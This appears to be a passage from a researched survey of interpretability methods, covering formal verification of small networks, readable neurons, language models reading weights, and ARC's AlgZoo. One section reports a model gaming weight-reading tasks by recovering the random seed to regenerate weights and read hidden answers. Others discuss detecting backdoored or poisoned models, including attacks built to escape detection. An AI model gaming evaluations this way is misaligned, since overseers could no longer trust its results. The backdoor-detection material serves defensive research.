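| Search for disagreements | No mismatch on the inputs tried | Any model that the researcher can query, though some searches need its weights |
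| Formal equivalence check | No mismatch anywhere in a stated set of inputs | Very small networks, or small circuits from larger ones |

Searching for mismatches is often much more efficient than testing random inputs, as the L* counterexamples and the long-list attack showed. But a search that finds none gives no upper limit on the mismatch rate, because the researcher didn't choose the inputs at random.

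Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small networks to learn rules about family trees and graphs, then tried to prove that each network had learned the right rule. These tasks don't involve sequences, but a proof for a bracket network would follow similar steps.

In the first step, a program extracts a formula from the network. It tracks ranges of values through the network and divides the possible inputs into cases until the sign of the output is certain in each. One network classified people by whether they have a father in the data. Its output always lay between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for people without one, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for people with one. The network therefore computes the rule "there is some y who is the father of x" for any number of people in the data.

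The second step checks whether the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended rule. For many of these formulas, the program can reduce any counterexample to the few objects the formula mentions, so checking a finite number of small cases shows whether the two are equivalent on graphs of every size.

Both steps succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. Of the remaining 44 attempts, 18 ended with a counterexample and 26 without a verdict. Twelve of the networks without a verdict made no mistakes on the test inputs, but at least two of those twelve were wrong.

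Those two networks had to recognise nodes with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges. Their formulas also included an irrelevant condition, that the graph contain at least one node that wasn't red. Each node in the test data was red with a probability of 25%, and the smallest graphs had ten nodes, so even among these only about one in a million would be all red. Each network had made 37,200 correct predictions on 1,140 graphs, which almost certainly included no all-red graphs. Hara and Watanabe noticed the extra condition in the formulas, built all-red graphs, and confirmed that both networks failed on them.

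However, a missing proof is not evidence of an error. Another of the twelve networks had learned the correct rule, but its formula contained a redundant part that the checker failed to simplify.

In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe compared ways of deciding when to accept a network. They trained ten small networks on each of two simple graph tasks. When a check failed, they added its counterexample to the training loss and continued.

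| Basis for acceptance | Networks accepted, out of 20 | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required properties, such as symmetry | 20 | 12 |
| Agreement on eight fixed graphs | 17 | 2 |
| Exact equivalence | 13 | 0 |

Checking against the eight graphs led to 15 correct networks, two more than the exact check. The choice of counterexamples affects how well training goes, so a stricter check doesn't necessarily produce more correct networks. The exact check's advantage is that every network it accepts is correct. It worked equally well when it returned only a verdict and a counterexample, without revealing the target formula.

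### The reach of formal proofs

Hara and Watanabe's networks had circuits with only 12 hidden nodes. Each extraction was limited to 6 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes, and 34 of the 294 checks ran out of one or the other. Lee and colleagues, who used a logic solver to find errors in Transformer Programs, likewise report that verification takes so much computation that they are limited to small sets of inputs. Hara and Watanabe's proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its results.

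Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state programs from small recurrent networks and proved the programs correct for inputs of any length. The networks read a symbol from a grid, write a symbol and move, much like a Turing machine. The training data recorded each step an expert program took but not its internal states. One network with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 such recordings to simulate Turing machines whose descriptions were written on the grid. The proofs apply to the extracted programs. Extending them to the networks requires further assumptions about the networks' stability, which the researchers support with experiments.

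In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver that either proves a claim about a transformer circuit or returns a counterexample. One claim concerned a short program for choosing the closing quotation mark in code. The program agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver found that on the input `! " !` the program chose a double mark where the circuit chose a single one.

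Direct proofs were possible for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task, but impractical for a model the size of GPT-2, mainly because attention multiplies variable quantities together. Somani therefore looked for sparse circuits and tested them on new prompts. One circuit for brackets was right on every prompt used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt got 255 of 256 right. A third got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

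Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. This meant removing layer normalisation, replacing an attention head with a short symbolic program, and adjusting only the weights that connect that program to the rest of the model. The resulting circuit for quotation marks passed every check on a list of 1,280 prompts. Running each prompt would have been enough to establish that the answers were right. The proof adds that small changes to the final activations can't alter them. If the right answer leads the wrong one by a margin m, and u and v are the output weights of the two answers, the choice stays the same as long as no activation changes by as much as

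m / Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The smallest such limit on any prompt was 0.015.

The proof covers only the prompts on the list, and Somani reports a counterexample outside it. The proof also doesn't explain how the model worked before the replacement. When Somani disabled the two attention heads that the search had first selected, the original model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly through another mechanism.

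Some researchers prove a minimum accuracy for a model, or find circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous range of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both approaches remain limited to small models.

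## Reading the network's own neurons and weights

An explanation based on a surrogate can be wrong because the surrogate differs from its target. A researcher who has the weights could avoid this error by studying the network directly. This long seemed hopeless for language models because individual neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are much easier to read than they look, and others found that language models can work out what some networks do from their weights alone.

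### The case for native neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of Goodfire, argues that much of the field took a detour. Researchers believed that superposition mixes unrelated concepts in the same neurons, so they trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence for superposition.

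Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that small networks will mix unrelated concepts.

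In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the connection was arbitrary.

A neuron has two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on which activations the researcher ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam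 engines.

### Circuits made of neurons

A program needs connections between neurons as well as labels for them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Their test task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output, where each number mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They scored each circuit by

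faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one. The three values come from letting only the circuit's neurons, no neurons, or all neurons work normally, while the rest stay at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and disabling them removed almost all of the preference.

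Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units as circuits made of neurons. But autoencoder circuits can also include an error term that nobody can interpret, which neuron circuits don't have.

The method still relies on an approximation, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using a linearised version of the model for each input, much like the local replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model, so an error in the linear version could lead to a poor choice of neurons but could not make a poor choice look good.

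### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) is the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

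Language model agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them in words. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from its description. Putting these values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
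- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A description that only mentions ships would separate passages about the Titanic from random text, but not from passages about other ships. The repair test is harder because it runs the description inside the network. It also shows that the description is itself a kind of surrogate, which here fails to repair about a quarter of the repairable damage. Studying native neurons removes the error in the units of analysis, but any description short enough for a person to read can still misdescribe the neurons.

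### Objections to the neuron results

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, and a person trying to follow the computation has to deal with that number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

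The original test also left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's result. The router may also account for part of the apparent order. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and an ordinary clustering method produced almost the same effect.

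These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit, because preserving every prediction takes far more neurons than making one grammatical choice. But they mean that readable neurons alone would not give a short program for a whole language model.

Weak activations are another difficulty. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the full range. Ignoring weak activations might be safe on ordinary text, where removing them has little effect, but might not be on text that an attacker has designed. In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters raises the same worry about the descriptions, and proposes testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

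*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) partly answers the objection that neurons mix concepts by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the token "John" more likely. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

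In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer models about as well as trained methods do.

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, parts of the network might still need a second model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, which has much more to store, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the signals that pass between readable neurons would still need to be separated. In the depth-four bracket network, a correct label for every neuron would also not explain how an attention head averages the brackets, or why long strings cause errors.

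### Language models that read weights

Reading neurons usually involves running the network and recording its activations. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that a language model can sometimes work from the weights alone. They gave GPT-6 Astra, without tools, the 17,253 weights of a small network that plays a video game. It correctly identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence, and was also right about three other games.

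Critics soon pointed out that the set-up revealed a lot about the games. The games take place on a grid, and the prompt labelled each input channel with a role such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to plot the size of the first-layer weights for each grid cell. In Breakout, the weights for the "agent" channel form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves, so a person could probably identify the game too.

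In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) shows that some experiments gave Astra only raw weights, while those on language models let it write Python. In one of the language-model experiments, Astra used a known method from Elhage and colleagues to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small models. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers this the strongest part of that experiment because Astra's lists matched the measured heads exactly. Astra failed in all four attempts to pick the more sycophantic of two language models from their weights alone.

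### A written network turned back into Python

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending this work. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked two agents, one using Astra and one using Claude Opus 5.5, to translate a Breakout network into Python. The agents could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. In outline, both found this strategy:

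```python
landing = predict_column(ball, direction)  # allows for bounces
if landing < paddle:
    action = "left"
elif landing > paddle:
    action = "right"
else:
    action = "stay"
```

Both programs matched the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network ignores the bricks. The translation required no surrogate and took each agent only a few minutes.

However, no training process had produced this network. Astra had written its weights itself, after designing a strategy for the game. The result looks very different from a network trained by reinforcement learning:

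| | Network that Astra wrote | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 4% | Nearly all |
| Typical size of a nonzero weight | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

The large weights make many units behave like on/off switches, which translate easily into "if" statements. Recovering a program from such a network is more like decompiling Tracr's output than explaining a network that learned its own method.

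Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights without letting it use tools. Astra mostly recovered the layout of the board. One game was Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought the player catches a mole by stepping on it. In another game, it never noticed that an enemy ship fires the hazards. A program has to include such rules, which the layout doesn't contain. The comparison with the Breakout network is not quite fair, because the agents that translated that one could use Python.

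Audits of language models had a similar limit. Astra received two 190-million-parameter models, one of which had learned to write gibberish after a trigger word. It picked the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was present only at the end of training, it picked correctly in seven of ten runs, which could easily be luck. It never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

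### Constructed and learned weights

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, compared written and trained networks more systematically. Their 210 tasks include reading, repairing, merging and verifying small networks. Astra could write analysis code and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. Astra passed all 478 attempts on networks whose weights the researchers constructed with a program.

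In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 units contained six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, while a single run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a pair of counters with periods of 4 and 6 returns to its starting position after 12 steps. Astra solved all 20 versions of the task without running the network.

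Most task families had several levels of difficulty. The average pass rates were:

| Networks | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed weights | 100% | 100% |
| Learned weights, answer doesn't depend on unseen data | 100% | 84% |
| Learned weights, answer depends on unseen data | 78% | 55% |

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani raised the tasks' difficulty to find where Astra began to fail, so the declines partly reflect how they chose the levels. Still, 241 of its 243 failures involved learned weights.

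In the failures the researchers examined, Astra relied on assumptions it had not properly checked. One task was to merge pairs of similar dog breeds in a photo classifier, and Astra averaged the output weights of the two breeds. If a photo scores 10 for its own breed and 2 for the other, the average is 6, so an unrelated class with a score of 7 wins. Taking the larger of each pair of weights worked on eight of ten networks, because the classifier's features are never negative. Astra found this rule itself once the researchers told it that fact.

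It is also possible to get the right answer without understanding the computation. In early versions of some tasks, Astra tried to recover the random seed used to set the initial weights, and succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. It could then regenerate those weights and read off hidden answers. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks.

On 30 attempts chosen from the tasks where Astra had done worst, Astra passed 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Choosing Astra's worst tasks exaggerates the improvement, but Astra's failures evidently don't mark a fixed limit. The networks in these tasks were all small. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which tested agents on networks of up to 7 billion parameters, found that they could read small networks but not yet patch language models.

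### Reading or recognising?

A correct description might also come from familiarity with the kind of network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the weights of image classifiers as text. The classifiers had about 125,000 parameters. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photographs in ten categories, from a pattern in the output weights that separates the four vehicle categories from the six animal ones.

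Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. This doesn't affect the network's method, and someone who could trace the features from image to output should still identify the vehicles. Claude found the group of four in its new position but named the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so all nine pairs of categories it interpreted were wrong. It described a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and labelled an output for trees "frog".

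Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of popular datasets. The reordering test is a good way to separate the two, but Ahmed ran it only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader, so the experiment is weak evidence of what Claude could do with code.

### Weight Oracles

A language model can also be trained to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first tried to have it predict a transformer's output from its weights in one pass. On the MLP step alone, it got stuck at 45% accuracy because it had learned a shortcut that ignores the MLP's weights. They then had the model do only the multiplications by each weight matrix and used ordinary code to combine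 the results. Accuracy on new transformers then reached 99%.

Simulating a network does not explain it, so Kabra and colleagues trained a second version to answer questions such as whether a transformer has dead neurons. Its training data included harmless faults but no backdoors. They then used its answers to score 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers for suspicious features. On the standard backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93, which means a randomly chosen backdoored network scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks, some of which were designed to escape detection. Simple statistics of the weights did better than this method on the attack they suited but worse than chance on some others.

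At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. The oracle detects signs that tend to accompany a backdoor but does not recover the mechanism, so it can help choose which network to examine but cannot show what program that network runs.

### Understanding 32 parameters

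Full access to the weights does not guarantee an explanation, even for a tiny network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge. Hilton reported in *AlgZoo* (January 2026) that the largest one ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest its researchers had studied closely had 432, and they did not fully understand it.

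The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. It is a simple recurrent network with 16 hidden units, so it has 16 weights from the input, 16 × 16 = 256 between hidden units, and 16 × 10 = 160 to the outputs. Finite-state machines don't suit this task well either, because the network has to compare continuous quantities.

Under ARC's demanding standard for understanding a network, an explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its structure, without generalising from test results. An estimate of one in ten, based only on there being ten possible answers, meets this requirement but is a poor estimate.

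The practical test compares the estimate with one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 1,000 random inputs measures its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Hilton writes that matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how unlikely the network's performance still seems after the explanation. Suppose someone generates 64 random networks and keeps the best, which answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Guessing would get all 20 right once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the result has 20 bits of surprise. Choosing the best of 64 accounts for only 6 of those bits. An explanation might show that all 20 answers follow from the signs of six weights, each of which had an even chance of being right. That leaves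 6 bits of surprise, which the selection accounts for, so the explanation is a full understanding by ARC's standard.

A description of a neuron can predict when it is active without explaining why the network is as accurate as it is. Someone could label all 16 hidden units of the small network and still be unable to estimate its accuracy. This helps reconcile AlgZoo with Cammarata's claim that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

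### Choosing a route

The best route depends on what a researcher can observe and what they want to explain.

| Route | Access needed | Scale reached | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on outputs | Outputs | Any model that answers queries | Gives the same answers by another method |
| Decompilation to D-RASP | Weights | Small transformers with up to four layers | Misses methods that the language can't express |
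| Transcoders | Weights and activations | Commercial language models | Features that the network doesn't use |
| Native neurons | Weights and activations | Models with up to trillions of parameters | Descriptions that omit weak or unusual activations |
| Weight reading by a language model | Weights | Full programs only for small constructed networks | Familiar patterns and unchecked assumptions |
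| Weight Oracles | Weights | About 2,000 parameters | False alarms |
| ARC's estimates | Weights | 32 parameters | Wrong estimate of accuracy |

A researcher who has the weights has little reason to treat a surrogate as the final explanation. A surrogate can still be the quickest way to form a hypothesis. The researcher can test a hypothesis by running the network, whether it came from a surrogate, from examining a neuron or from a language model's reading of the weights.

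When a company provides only a model's outputs, the first method in the table is the only one available, and a surrogate is necessary. Evidence from inside a similar open model can't substitute for evidence from inside the company's model, since Chlenski and colleagues found that models often agree on an answer but not on what supports it.
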